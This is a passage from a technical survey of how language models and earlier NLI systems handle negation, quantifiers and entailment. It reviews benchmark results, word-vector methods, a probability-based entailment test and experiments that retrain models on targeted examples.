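Without instruction tuning, which is further training that teaches a model to follow instructions, the models in the 2023 study mostly labelled pairs no better than chance. The largest version of GPT-Neo, with 6 billion parameters, scored 21.1% on the RTE pairs with added negation. Exactly 21.1% of those pairs are labelled entailment, so the model may have answered "true" every time. A model that cannot do the task at all will show no benefit from size, with or without negation in the pairs.

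The study also tested larger models outside this series. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored 26.7% on the SNLI pairs with added negation, while InstructGPT, a related instruction-tuned model, scored 64.0%. InstructGPT also did better on the MultiNLI and RTE pairs and on NaN-NLI. The exception was a set of 200 pairs by Geiger and colleagues that all contain "not" and change one noun. Guessing would score 50% on these pairs, but InstructGPT scored 47%, and 40% when the prompt included a warning that the question required reasoning about negation.

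To measure the effect of negation more directly, Vrabcová and colleagues took pairs from SNLI and from FEVER, a dataset for checking claims against Wikipedia, and negated each hypothesis. For example, if the premise is that a film called *Quay* premiered in New York, "Quay premiered in LA" is false and "Quay didn't premiere in LA" is true. A model that handles negation well should be equally accurate on the original and negated versions. The table shows how much accuracy fell on the negated versions in English.

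| Family and sizes, in billions of parameters | Fall on FEVER | Fall on SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (3, 8, 70) | 12.2%, 7.4%, 1.4% | 7.6%, 8.6%, 5.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 (1.5, 7, 72) | 28.0%, 5.3%, 2.4% | 33.8%, 16.9%, 14.1% |
| Mistral (12, 22, 123) | 8.6%, 3.6%, 1.5% | 5.2%, 24.3%, 11.1% |

On FEVER, the fall is smaller for larger models in all three families, and the pattern is similar in the other languages. The largest model in each family lost between 1.2% and 4.5%, depending on the language. The SNLI results are less regular, and the largest Mistral model did worse than the smallest. Averaged over datasets and languages, the correlation between size and robustness to negation was 0.87, but this is based on only nine models.

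Vrabcová and colleagues suggest that SNLI is harder because its labels depend more on common sense. SNLI also assumes that both sentences describe the same scene, which may add to the difficulty. If a premise about a race car contradicts "A man is driving down a lonely road", the test counts "A man isn't driving down a lonely road" as true. A model that treats the second sentence as possibly being about another man on another road would answer "false" to both versions. It would be marked right on the affirmative version and wrong on the negated one, so an error caused by how it interpreted the scene would look like a problem with negation.

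The two findings are compatible if size helps only once a model can do the task. Differences in training data could also explain part of the conflict, since the later models are two to four years newer. A tester could separate these explanations by running base and instruction-tuned versions of the same models, in several sizes, on both sets of pairs. Truong and colleagues found in a small trial that ChatGPT did well on difficult examples, and warned that their results might not hold for newer models.

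### Separating negation from other contradictions

MacCartney's seven relations separate negation from alternation, in which both sentences can be false, but the three NLI labels do not. *Thunder-NUBench* (Lee et al., 2025) therefore tests whether models can tell a negation from other contradictions by asking them to choose the negation of a sentence from four options.

One of their sentences is "He submitted the report and attended the meeting." The options could look like this:

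| Option | Type | Compared with the original | NLI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| He did not submit the report or did not attend the meeting. | standard negation | exactly one is true | contradiction |
| He submitted the report and did not attend the meeting. | local negation | both can be false | contradiction |
| Only his colleague submitted the report and attended the meeting. | contradiction | both can be false | contradiction |
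| He handed in the report and went to the meeting. | paraphrase | both true or both false | entailment |

Only the first option is correct. The first three options would all have the same label in an ordinary NLI test, so the test could not show whether a model can tell them apart.

The benchmark has 1,261 test items. Larger models generally did better, and instruction tuning usually helped, though some Qwen3 models did as well or better without it. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters chose the wrong option 46–54% of the time with no solved examples and 33–37% of the time with five. Random guessing would be wrong 75% of the time. Local negation accounted for 66–88% of Llama's errors, so the model usually chose an option with a negation, but often one with the wrong scope. It did worst on sentences joined by "and", "but" or "or".

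Some of the correct answers follow a rule from formal logic that many people would not apply. For example, So and colleagues take the negation of "If I study hard, I will pass the bar exam" to be "I study hard and I won't pass". They cite psychological research in which people often accepted other answers, such as "If I study hard, I won't pass". A model that gets such an item wrong may only be using "if" as most people do.

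### Answering "What is not the capital of Spain?"

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, tested whether models that can answer a question can also avoid that answer when the question is negated. They paired ordinary questions, such as "What is the capital of Spain?", with negated versions, such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" Any city except Madrid is a good answer to the second question. The questions come from six benchmarks covering facts, logical reasoning and images. Each question has four negated versions, with "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means".

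The researchers looked only at questions that a model had answered correctly without the negation. They counted how often the model gave the same answer to the negated version and, when the answer changed, checked whether the new answer was of the right type, such as a city.

| Model | Correct on original question | Same answer under negation | New answers of the right type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4B | 32.6% | 60.9% | 94.3% |
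| Gemma 3, 12B | 41.9% | 52.6% | 96.8% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 44.8% | 37.4% | 97.8% |
| Qwen3.5, 9B | 47.2% | 47.1% | 96.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 39.3% | 71.1% | 87.2% |
| OLMo 3, 7B | 32.4% | 54.0% | 93.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3% | 52.0% | 95.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3% | 39.7% | 95.3% |

The Llama and OLMo models cannot process images, so their averages cover four benchmarks instead of six. Within the Gemma family, larger models repeated fewer answers, which agrees with the later of the two studies of model size. But GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, both commercial models, repeated 52.0% and 39.7% of their answers. Both did worst on SynthWorlds, a reasoning benchmark, where they repeated about two-thirds of their answers.

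Some repeats may have a cause other than poor handling of negation. People rarely ask what is *not* the capital of Spain, so a model might treat the "not" as a mistake. The researchers checked that the questions were grammatical and unambiguous, but such questions can still be unnatural.

The six open models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it. If a model used its knowledge of the right answer to rule that answer out, greater confidence should make repetition less common. Models also tended to give certain answers to negated questions, such as "Paris" for capitals, and were especially likely to fail when one of these was the answer they had to avoid.

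To find out why, Yoon and colleagues examined four of the open models, chiefly the 12-billion-parameter Gemma. They looked at attention heads, which carry information from one word's position to another, and at neurons, which can make particular answers more or less likely. In the cases where Gemma successfully changed its answer, they found three effects of negation:

- Some attention heads took less information from words such as "Spain", which weakened the original answer.
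- Other heads took more information from phrases such as "the capital of", which kept the answer within the right category.
- Certain neurons promoted a favourite alternative, such as "Paris".

Negation shifted Gemma's internal state in a similar direction for different questions. Subtracting this shift restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases, which is evidence that the shift helps cause the change in answer. The researchers contrast this with studies suggesting that people first retrieve the original meaning and then use it to work out what to exclude. Gemma instead weakened one answer and strengthened another, without a reliable check that the two differed.

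When Gemma repeated an answer, the same effects were weaker. One head's attention to words such as "Spain" fell from 36.3% to 8.6% when Gemma succeeded, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when it failed. Artificially strengthening the effects corrected about 42% of the failures. Weak suppression therefore explains many of the errors, but the other 58% need a stronger correction or another explanation.

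The proposed remedy, Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT), teaches a model to change its preferences more when it was more confident in the original answer. A logit is the score a model gives to a possible next token before converting the scores to probabilities. Let z be the logits for the original question and z' those for the negated one. The training target is

z + β(z' − z), with β ≥ 1.

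At β = 1, the target is the model's existing output for the negated question, and a larger β exaggerates the effect of the negation. Suppose "Madrid" and "Paris" score 10 and 6 on the original question, and 8 and 7 on the negated one, so "Madrid" still wins. With β = 2, the scores become 6 and 8, and "Paris" wins by 2. ALiT chooses the smallest β that puts some alternative ahead by a fixed fraction of the original lead. If that fraction is one half, the original lead of 4 requires a margin of 2, so ALiT chooses β = 2.

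The researchers trained Gemma on questions from one benchmark, PopQA, and compared ALiT with three established methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on chosen answers, unlikelihood training makes the original answer less probable, and direct preference optimisation trains the model to prefer one answer to another. Answer diversity is the share of answers in a category that differ from the most common answer.

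| Training | Answers changed, PopQA | Answers changed, other benchmarks | Right type, other benchmarks | Answer diversity, other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 58.1% | 46.9% | 96.6% | 80.1% |
| ALiT | 96.6% | 85.0% | 97.6% | 76.3% |
| supervised fine-tuning | 96.8% | 86.5% | 99.1% | 39.1% |
| unlikelihood training | 100.0% | 89.4% | 57.7% | 84.5% |
| direct preference optimisation | 100.0% | 99.2% | 52.6% | 83.7% |

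ALiT was the only method that greatly reduced repetition while keeping the answers relevant and varied. Gemma's average score on four general tests barely changed, from 78.0% to 77.7%. But ALiT did not remove the underlying weakness. When Gemma had to avoid the answer it was otherwise most likely to give, it gave a different one in only 40.2% of cases with ALiT, up from 34.2%. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the figure to 18.8%.

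### Producing an answer and labelling a pair

The repetition rates do not estimate how often these models would mislabel an NLI pair, because a model could fail a negated question and still label the corresponding pair correctly. In "What is not the capital of Spain?", the words "capital" and "Spain" both make "Madrid" a likely answer, but the model has to give a different one. In the corresponding NLI pair, the premise is "Madrid is the capital of Spain" and the hypothesis is "Madrid is not the capital of Spain". The prompt already contains both sentences, and the model does not have to avoid "Madrid" to give the correct answer, "contradiction". Some small open models do label simple negated pairs almost perfectly.

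Labelling an NLI pair can also be harder than answering a question that contains a negation. Such a question can have many correct answers, such as any city except Madrid, but an NLI pair has only one correct label, which may depend on the scope of the negation and on whether one term is more general than another. A model can correctly answer "Paris" and still fail to label "did not fall off a horse" as entailing "did not fall off a racehorse".

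InstructGPT's performance on negation differed between labelling sentence pairs and completing text, but not always in the same direction. She et al. gave it unfinished stories, such as one about Glen, who does or does not enjoy maths and finds that a new school requires calculus. Its endings fitted the story 92% of the time without solved examples and 95% with them, although it had often mislabelled the ScoNe pairs. Truong et al. asked it to complete factual sentences such as "Ibuprofen isn't a kind of". It favoured wrong words, such as "painkiller", slightly more than GPT-3 did, even though it was better at labelling most kinds of negated pair. The stories allow many endings, while the factual sentences strongly suggest the words that the negation rules out. A fair comparison of labelling with answering would use the same facts and negations in both tasks.

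## What word statistics teach a model about entailment

Word vectors and language models both learn from ordinary text, which has no labels for which sentences entail which. According to the distributional hypothesis, they can still learn about meaning from this text, because words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. But words with similar meanings need not entail each other, and "all" and "not" occur in almost every context.

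### What similarity leaves out

Programs usually compare two vectors u and v by their cosine similarity, u·v/(‖u‖‖v‖), which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it cannot show that "dog" entails "animal" but not the other way round.

Opposites such as "hot" and "cold" also get similar vectors, because both occur with words like "water", "weather" and "drink". A program that treated words with similar vectors as interchangeable would label "The soup is hot" and "The soup is cold" as an entailment.

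The words "not" and "all" have few characteristic neighbours. Many programs weight the neighbours of a word by pointwise mutual information, log[p(a, b)/(p(a)p(b))], which compares how often words a and b occur together with how often they would by chance. The value is high for "dog" and "bark" but close to zero for "not" and most verbs, so the vector built from these values for "not" contains little information.

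A model that only adds up word vectors cannot represent the scope of "not", even with a better vector for that word. "A dog that did not bark chased the cat" and "A dog that barked did not chase the cat" have almost the same sum, but only the first entails "A dog chased the cat".

### Similarity and the labels in SNLI

Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, measured how closely similarity follows the labels in SNLI, using a small transformer that turns a whole text into one vector, called an embedding. Adeola also trained a simple classifier to predict the label from the two embeddings and the absolute differences between them. The last column gives the results after extra training.

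| Measure | Original model | After extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine, entailment | 0.52 | 0.89 |
| Average cosine, neutral | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| Average cosine, contradiction | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Classifier accuracy, three labels | 71.1% | 52.9% |
| Classifier accuracy, neutral pairs removed | 87.5% | 70.4% |

Similarity carries some information about SNLI's labels, probably in part because many of SNLI's contradictions describe a different activity, such as sitting on a couch instead of running in a field. Contradictions made by adding "not" would probably be much more similar to their premises.

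Unlike the cosine, the classifier can take the direction of entailment into account, because it receives the two embeddings separately. But it can also use the hypothesis alone. Gururangan and colleagues' classifier scored 67% on SNLI without any premises, so Adeola's classifier may have reached 71% with little use of the relation between the sentences. The comparison is rough, because Adeola's classifier had only about 9,800 training pairs.

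The extra training was meant to make the model more sensitive to facts. Adeola compared each original text with a near-copy that changed one fact, such as "magnesium" to "beryllium", and with a rewrite that kept all the facts. In 99.6% of 8,327 cases, the original model placed the false near-copy closer to the original text than it placed the rewrite. This was partly because the rewrites were about five times as long as the originals, but the near-copies were closer on average even when the rewrites were relatively short.

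After training on such examples, the model placed the rewrite closer in 29.4% of cases, up from 0.4%, but its embeddings became less useful for SNLI. The training rewarded the model for placing texts with exactly the same facts close together, while an entailed hypothesis may leave out some of the premise's facts. In one of Adeola's examples, a caption about someone in an orange shirt entails a shorter caption that doesn't mention the shirt.

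### Including contexts instead of comparing them

Cosine similarity is not the only way to compare word vectors. Geffet and Dagan (2005), in *The Distributional Inclusion Hypotheses and Lexical Entailment*, proposed an asymmetric alternative, based on two hypotheses:

- If word v entails word w, then w also occurs in all the contexts characteristic of v.
- If w occurs in all the contexts characteristic of v, then v probably entails w.

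For example, "animal" should occur in the typical contexts of "dog", but "dog" should be missing from some typical contexts of "animal".

Geffet and Dagan tested about 200 pairs of nouns in both directions. They took up to 100 characteristic contexts of each noun and checked whether the other noun also appeared in them, first in 18 million words of news and then on the web. Each context included a grammatical relation, such as being the object of a particular verb. Without these relations, almost every noun appeared in the contexts of every other.

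| | All contexts included | Some contexts missing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 97 | 16 | 113 |
| No entailment | 42 | 245 | 287 |

Eighty-six percent of the entailing pairs passed the inclusion test, and 70% of the pairs that passed were entailments, compared with 28% of all pairs. Most of the 16 entailing pairs that failed involved ambiguous words. For example, "capital" can entail "town", but it can also mean money, and "town" does not occur in the same financial contexts. The 42 pairs that passed without entailment included "valley" and "town", which share many geographical contexts.

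Inclusion therefore partly solves the problem of direction for nouns, but it does not deal with the rest of the sentence. A program like NatLog could take the relation between the nouns from word statistics but would still need its rules for upward and downward positions.

### Entailment between quantifier phrases

In *Entailment above the word level in distributional semantics* (2012), Baroni, Bernardi and colleagues asked whether word statistics could also capture quantifiers. They treated phrases such as "all dogs" as single units and recorded which words occurred in the same sentence as each phrase in a corpus of 2.83 billion words and punctuation marks. They then trained a classifier on pairs of phrases with the same noun and tested it on quantifier combinations that were not in its training data.

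The classifier labelled 78% of 15,992 pairs correctly, while always answering "no entailment" would have scored 53%. The table shows some of the results, with "dogs" standing for any noun.

| First phrase | Second phrase | Gold label | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| all dogs | some dogs | entailment | 99% |
| many dogs | some dogs | entailment | 86% |
| most dogs | many dogs | entailment | 18% |
| some dogs | all dogs | no entailment | 99% |
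| many dogs | no dogs | no entailment | 52% |
| few dogs | many dogs | no entailment | 20% |

The classifier had trouble with opposites, accepting about half the inferences from "many" to "no" and 80% of those from "few" to "many". The low score on "most" and "many" is less worrying because the gold label is doubtful. For example, two out of three dogs is most of the dogs, but hardly many.

The overall score is also less impressive than it looks, because the second quantifier alone often predicts the label. All the pairs ending in "some" are entailments, and none of those ending in "all", "every" or "each" are. Labelling a pair "entailment" whenever the second quantifier is "some", "several", "many" or "either" would get 84% right. The comparison favours this rule, because we can choose it after seeing the labels, while the classifier had to label new combinations. Still, the classifier may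 have learned which quantifiers make weak claims without learning to compare two quantifiers.

Baroni and colleagues also tried a measure of inclusion on the quantifier phrases. It had worked for nouns, but it did no better than simple baselines on quantifier phrases. Text evidently contains some trace of entailment between these phrases, but not in the form of one phrase's contexts including the other's. The method is limited to phrases that occur at least 100 times, since it does not build the vector for "all dogs" from those for "all" and "dogs". The test doesn't cover upward and downward positions, because the noun stays the same and there is no verb.

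### Negation as a choice among alternatives

Germán Kruszewski and colleagues argued in 2016 that word vectors are better suited to negation in conversation than to logical negation. "This is not a dog" usually suggests something similar to a dog, such as a wolf, rather than a skyscraper. Similarity between word vectors predicts well which alternatives people find plausible.

This may help explain how a model finds a relevant answer to "What is not the capital of Spain?", but it does not give the right NLI labels. "This is not a dog" is neutral toward "This is a wolf", even if a wolf is a plausible alternative. "This is not a dog" contradicts "This is a poodle", although "poodle" is also very similar to "dog".

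### Entailment from sentence probabilities

Language models provide another statistic, the probability that one sentence follows another. In 2022, William Merrill, Alex Warstadt and Tal Linzen proved that an ideal language model's probabilities reveal entailment if the people who wrote its training text avoided redundancy. *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the idea with the sentence "I have two cats". A speaker is unlikely to continue with "I don't have a cat", which is a contradiction, or with "I have a cat", which adds nothing. "One is orange" is a more natural continuation.

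The proof assumes that a speaker who has said x then says y with a probability proportional to

exp(i(y | x, w) − c(y)).

Here w is the situation as the speaker believes it to be, i(y | x, w) is the information that y adds for a listener who has heard x, and c(y) is a penalty for saying y, which is higher for long sentences. The information term is zero if y is redundant and negative if y is false.

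Let p(xy) be the probability of x followed by y, and p(x$) the probability of x followed by the end of the text. The test for whether x entails y is

score(x, y) = log p(xy) − log p(x$) − log p(yy) + log p(y$).

The score is zero if x entails y, for the following reasons:

1. If x entails y, saying y after x adds no information. Stopping after x adds none either. The two options differ only in cost, so p(xy)/p(x$) = exp(c($) − c(y)).
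2. Saying y twice is always redundant, so p(yy)/p(y$) equals exp(c($) − c(y)) too.
3. The score is the logarithm of the first ratio minus the logarithm of the second. The ratios are equal, so the score is zero.

The table applies the test to "I have two cats", using invented probabilities.

| Next sentence (y) | Label | p(xy)/p(x$) | p(yy)/p(y$) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I have a cat. | entailment | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
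| One is orange. | neutral | 0.5 | 0.05 | 2.3 |
| I don't have a cat. | contradiction | 0.0005 | 0.05 | −4.6 |

The converse does not quite hold. New information raises the score and the risk of being false lowers it, and the two effects can cancel. A sentence that is almost incompatible with the premise can therefore score zero without being entailed, as was acknowledged in a correction to the proof.

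The test also needs accurate probabilities for texts that hardly ever occur, such as "I have a cat. I have a cat." Counting sentences in a corpus would not provide them, because by the 2022 estimate it would take about 10¹⁷ training sentences, even for ten-word sentences. A language model can estimate the probability of a text it has never seen, but nothing in its training makes it estimate such odd repetitions well.

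### The test on real models

Merrill and colleagues ran the test in 2024 on several families of language models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2, with pairs from RTE, MultiNLI and two other broad datasets. The scores separated entailments from other pairs better than chance, but entailed hypotheses generally scored higher than neutral ones, whereas theory predicts that they score lower.

The reversal remained when the researchers left out contradictions, which should score below zero and so pull down the average for pairs without entailment. Models that predicted text better also separated the pairs better on the broad datasets. In a set of artificial pairs, inferences with "all" and "some" followed the reversed pattern, while those with "and" and "or" followed the original theory.

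The researchers suspected that people are more redundant than the theory assumes. They used two NLI models to search for sentences entailed by the five sentences before them, then removed mistakes by hand. Under cautious assumptions, the theory predicts at most about one such sentence in 20,000. They found about one in 400 on Wikipedia and one in 50 in a collection of news articles. In one example, a restaurant reviewer who had complained of finding a lemon in a beer added, "Not an orange- a lemon." About 44% of the entailed sentences repeated an earlier statement, and 36% were summaries or conclusions.

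People might repeat themselves in case the listener missed something. Merrill and colleagues devised a version of the test that should correct for this, but its results were still reversed. They consider explanations a more promising cause of the reversal. If x explains y, y is easier to process after x, which makes it a more likely continuation. This could raise the scores of entailed sentences, but it does not yet explain why "and" and "or" behave differently.

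A simpler possibility is that the reversed test partly measures topic. A hypothesis that shares words with the premise is a likely continuation whether or not the premise entails it, and McCoy and colleagues found that shared words usually accompany entailment in MultiNLI. Merrill and colleagues compared their results with a baseline that used only sentence length, which doesn't rule out an effect of topic. The experiment shows that next-word prediction teaches models something that correlates with entailment, but not that they have learned the relation itself.

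### Exact and vague quantifiers

The words around a quantifier give clues to which quantifier it is. Szymanik, who co-wrote a study on predicting missing quantifiers, reports that models did significantly better than people at guessing words such as "few" and "all" from a single sentence.

Using quantifiers to predict other words is a different skill. For example, "fly" should be less likely after "few birds" than after "most birds". *Probing Quantifier Comprehension in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that models' probabilities changed in the expected direction only about 50–60% of the time. But *Generics are not quantificational* (2026), which compares thousands of naturally occurring sentences, concludes that models' probabilities reflect many facts about what quantifiers mean.

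If models learn meaning from usage, we might expect them to handle vague quantifiers such as "many" better than exact ones such as "more than half". Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Are LLMs Models of Distributional Semantics?* by asking 15 models and 362 people questions such as "There are 500 balls. 234 of them are yellow. Are many balls yellow?" For each quantifier, they found the proportion at which the answer changed between "no" and "yes", and compared the models' thresholds with people's.

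Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models were closer to people on the exact quantifiers, the opposite of what they expected. But their table of average differences does not fully support this conclusion. The figures below are in percentage points.

| Models | many | more than half | few | less than half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open models, without instruction tuning | 21 | 31 | 16 | 34 |
| Open models, with instruction tuning | 16 | 31 | 10 | 21 |
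| GPT models | 16 | 7 | 28 | 17 |

Only the GPT models were closer to people on the exact quantifiers. If the columns for vague and exact quantifiers were swapped by mistake, the researchers' conclusion holds for the open models but not for GPT. They base their conclusion on a chart that groups the models differently, so it may be true of some groups, but it can't safely be generalized to language models as a whole.

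They also found, independently of these averages, that people's threshold for "many" stayed at about the same proportion whatever the total number of objects. But many of the models accepted a smaller proportion when the total was larger, perhaps because they treated a large number as "many" without relating it to the total.

A model may represent a quantifier's meaning roughly correctly and still use the word differently from people. In *Quantification and Object Perception in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Montero, Moskvina and colleagues (2025) asked people and models to describe pictures of 100 squares and circles with "a few", "some", "many" or "most". People typically chose "most" when they judged that 91–100% of the shapes were squares. Two reasoning models, o4-mini and GLM-4.6V, typically chose it at 51–70%. "Most" is literally true in both ranges, so this difference need not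 cause errors in a test with strict labels.

### How often training examples depend on negation

Negation is common in ordinary English but less common in the datasets used to fine-tune models. Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco (2022), in *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora*, examined eight of these datasets. They counted the sentences that contained a negation, including words such as "unhappy" and "avoid", and checked by hand whether removing it would change the correct answer. They also compared RoBERTa's scores on examples where the negation mattered with its scores on examples where it did not.

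| Dataset and task | Sentences with negation | Negations that do not matter | Score when negation matters | Score when it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, multiple-choice questions | 14.5% | 45.1% | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| COPA, causes and effects | 0.8% | none to check | – | – |
| QQP, equivalent questions | 8.1% | 97.4% | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| STS-B, similarity ratings | 7.1% | 95.6% | 0.57 | 0.85 |
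| QNLI, finding answers in text | 8.7% | 97.7% | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| WiC, word senses | 8.2% | 100% | – | 0.64 |
| WSC, pronouns | 26.2% | 100% | – | 0.59 |
| SST-2, opinions of films | 16.0% | 63.0% | 0.86 | 0.95 |

(The scores are F1, except for STS-B, where they are correlations with human ratings.)

In general-purpose English, 23–30% of sentences contain a negation. Only the WSC dataset, which has just 804 sentences, comes close to that share. In QQP, STS-B and QNLI, a model could ignore almost every negation and still give the right answer.

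In all five datasets that allow a comparison, RoBERTa did worse when the negation mattered. Judging by the percentages, the researchers found only about 10 important negations in STS-B, 20 in QNLI and 26 in QQP, so the evidence from those three is weak. CommonsenseQA and SST-2 have about 100 each, so their smaller gaps are more reliable.

These datasets test various language skills, and none of them uses the three NLI labels. But RTE, SNLI and MultiNLI have a similar shortage of examples that depend on negation. Fine-tuned models may therefore fail only because they have seen too few useful examples, which researchers can test by adding more. This explanation is less convincing for large language models, whose training text contains an enormous number of negations, though ordinary text seldom comes with labels showing what follows from them.

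## Retraining a model to find out whether its data were at fault

After training on MultiNLI, BERT labelled only 22.8% of the downward pairs in MED correctly. One common explanation for failures like this is that the architecture has no operation for combining the meanings of a sentence's parts, so the network can only learn patterns. Another is that the network could learn to combine meanings, but its training data hardly ever required it. MultiNLI, for instance, contains only 77 downward inferences. Researchers try to distinguish between these explanations by training a model on pairs that do depend on quantifiers or negation and then testing it again.

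### What retraining can decide

If a model quickly learns the missing skill and applies it to new combinations of words and quantifiers, its original data were probably at fault. If it learns only the patterns in the new examples, the architecture is a more likely cause. These outcomes look the same on a test that closely resembles the new examples, so the tester has to keep some material out of the retraining data. Rozanova and colleagues, for example, divided a set of training pairs so that no context (the sentence around the changed term) appears in both the training and the test data.

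Neither success nor failure after retraining shows conclusively whether the original data were at fault. A model may fail because the new examples are compatible with several rules, so any learner could pick the wrong one. It may succeed because the researchers supplied grammatical structure that an ordinary model would have to discover.

### Networks that receive the grammatical tree

Bowman's 2013 network was given each sentence's parse tree and followed it to combine the word vectors. It had to label each sentence pair with one of MacCartney's seven relations. The data were 12,000 pairs, divided into about 200 small sets that each contained one pattern of inference. When Bowman trained the network on 85% of every set, it labelled all the remaining pairs correctly.

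Bowman then removed entire patterns from the training data. The table shows accuracy on three of them, in sentences such as "Most dogs bark" and "No dogs bark".

| Quantifiers | Correct relation | Pattern removed for "bark" only | Pattern removed for every verb | All pairs with these two quantifiers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| most, no | alternation | 100% | 100% | 93.6% |
| two, all | independence | 0% | 100% | 94.7% |
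| some, no | negation | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the second row, accuracy rose from 0% to 100% when Bowman removed more data, so a lack of examples cannot explain the failure. In the last row, the network usually answered "alternation" instead of "negation". An ordinary NLI test would not detect this error, because both relations count as contradictions. Bowman suggests that the remaining examples may not have contained enough information to derive negation, the stronger relation. But when Bowman removed the pattern only for "bark", the network still saw it with other verbs.

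Bowman, Potts and Manning (2014), in *Recursive Neural Networks Can Learn Logical Semantics*, trained two similar networks on 27,000 pairs with quantifiers and negation. The networks scored 99.2% and 99.7% on pairs in which both sentences were new. But a network that only added up the word vectors scored 93.9%, so only a small share of the test pairs required the sentences' tree structure.

Their experiment with "and", "or" and "not" was harder. They trained the networks on logical formulas with up to four of these operators and tested them on formulas with up to twelve. Accuracy was above 98% on short formulas but declined steadily as formulas grew longer than those in training.

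These results support the data explanation only for networks that already have the tree. They also suggest that these networks learn an approximation that becomes less accurate as sentences get longer.

### Adding downward examples

In *HELP*, Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2019) tested the data explanation on ordinary NLI models. They created about 36,000 training pairs by replacing words with more general or specific ones, or by dropping phrases, and labelled the pairs by rule. About 21,000 are downward inferences and 8,000 are upward. Many of the sentences are odd. In one pair, "If there's no water, there's no whisky" entails "If there's no facility, there's no whisky". The researchers judged 146 of a sample of 500 pairs unnatural, but kept such pairs because they wanted the data for training.

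The table shows how BERT's accuracy on MED changed when Yanaka and colleagues added HELP to its MultiNLI training data.

| Type of pair in MED | MultiNLI only | MultiNLI and HELP |
|---|---|---|
| all upward pairs | 82.7% | 76.0% |
| all downward pairs | 22.8% | 70.3% |
| upward, with "or" | 4.2% | 32.3% |
| downward, with "or" | 80.4% | 40.6% |
| downward, with "and" | 24.5% | 40.6% |
| downward, with a conditional | 15.8% | 20.0% |
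| upward because two reversals cancel out | 74.2% | 28.7% |

The large gain on downward pairs supports the explanation that the training data were at fault. HELP and MED share only about 15% of their vocabulary, so BERT could not have achieved this gain just by memorizing words.

In the last row, by contrast, BERT got most of the pairs right before the extra training and most of them wrong afterwards. One such pair is "Every cook who is not a tall man ran", which entails "Every cook who is not a man ran". "Not" and the restrictor of "every" each reverse the direction of entailment, so "tall man" is in an upward position. BERT seems to have learned to reverse the direction whenever a sentence contains a downward operator, even when a second one cancels the first. DeBERTa made the same mistake on ScoNe after training on single negations. HELP contains some double reversals, such as the pair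 about whisky, but perhaps too few to teach the rule.

BERT also had trouble learning both directions at once. When the researchers trained it on only the upward pairs from HELP, its accuracy rose on upward pairs and fell on downward ones. Training on only the downward pairs had the opposite effect. This suggests that BERT partly learned which direction was more common, rather than how the quantifier determines the direction. MultiNLI may have limited this effect in the main experiment by supplying many upward examples.

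The choice of examples mattered more than their number. The GLUE diagnostic set, a collection of hand-written test pairs, has 30 downward problems. After training on MultiNLI, BERT's answers to these problems had a correlation of −0.68 with the gold labels, where zero is chance. Adding 500,000 artificial pairs with several quantifiers raised the correlation only to −0.49, but adding HELP raised it to 0.30.

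In the GLUE and FraCaS problems, every model got the same 68 pairs wrong, whether or not it was trained on HELP. In 44 of them, the hypothesis uses only words from the premise but does not follow, as in "He is either in London or in Paris" and "He is in London". In another 13, the hypothesis adds words and does follow. HELP has about 21,000 examples of these two kinds, so Yanaka and colleagues doubt that a shortage of data caused the errors.

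### Learning a fragment of logic

In *Probing Natural Language Inference Models through Semantic Fragments*, Richardson, Hu and colleagues (2019) found much faster learning. They generated pairs for eight fragments, each a small, precisely defined part of a language. Six were logic fragments, covering topics such as negation, quantifiers and counting, and two were about upward and downward positions. They briefly retrained three NLI models on up to 3,000 examples per fragment and chose the training settings that gave the best average score on the old and new tasks.

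| Model | Logic, before and after | Upward and downward positions, before and after | Change on MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 46.1%, 98.0% | 56.8%, 97.8% | −1.3 points |
| ESIM | 44.3%, 86.4% | 62.8%, 96.5% | −5.9 points |
| Decomposable Attention | 42.1%, 71.7% | 48.4%, 93.5% | −6.7 points |

(The "before" scores are for versions trained on SNLI. The retrained versions had first learned from MultiNLI, and in BERT's case from SNLI as well.)

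BERT needed only a few minutes of retraining and lost little of its general ability. It also did well when the upward and downward pairs were rewritten with new nouns and verbs, so it had not just memorised the vocabulary. This is good evidence that the original data were inadequate.

The retraining result is weaker evidence that BERT learned to combine meanings, because the same grammar produced the training and test sentences. Decomposable Attention ignores word order yet reached 93.5% on the fragments about positions, so a high score on them does not require a full understanding of sentence structure. Richardson and colleagues also leave open how far models can generalize beyond a fragment.

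### Whether the training examples are sufficient

A model's failure after retraining is informative only if the training examples contained enough information for it to succeed. *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* (Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues, 2019) calls a training set fair if a simple program can learn the task perfectly from it. The program receives the tree and the correct value of every part, and records what each operator does to each input.

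They illustrate this with eight logical formulas. In the version below, "just" stands for an operator that changes nothing. Four of the formulas are enough for training.

| Training sentence | Value of the part after "then" | Value of the whole sentence |
|---|---|---|
| If true, then just false. | false | false |
| If true, then not false. | true | true |
| If false, then not true. | false | true |
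| If false, then just true. | true | true |

The program can now evaluate the new sentence "If true, then not true". The third row shows that "not true" is false, and the first row shows that "if true, then false" is false. Without the third row, the program could not determine what "not" does to "true". Two of Bowman's three tests are unfair for the same reason, because they removed all the examples of an operation that the network needed.

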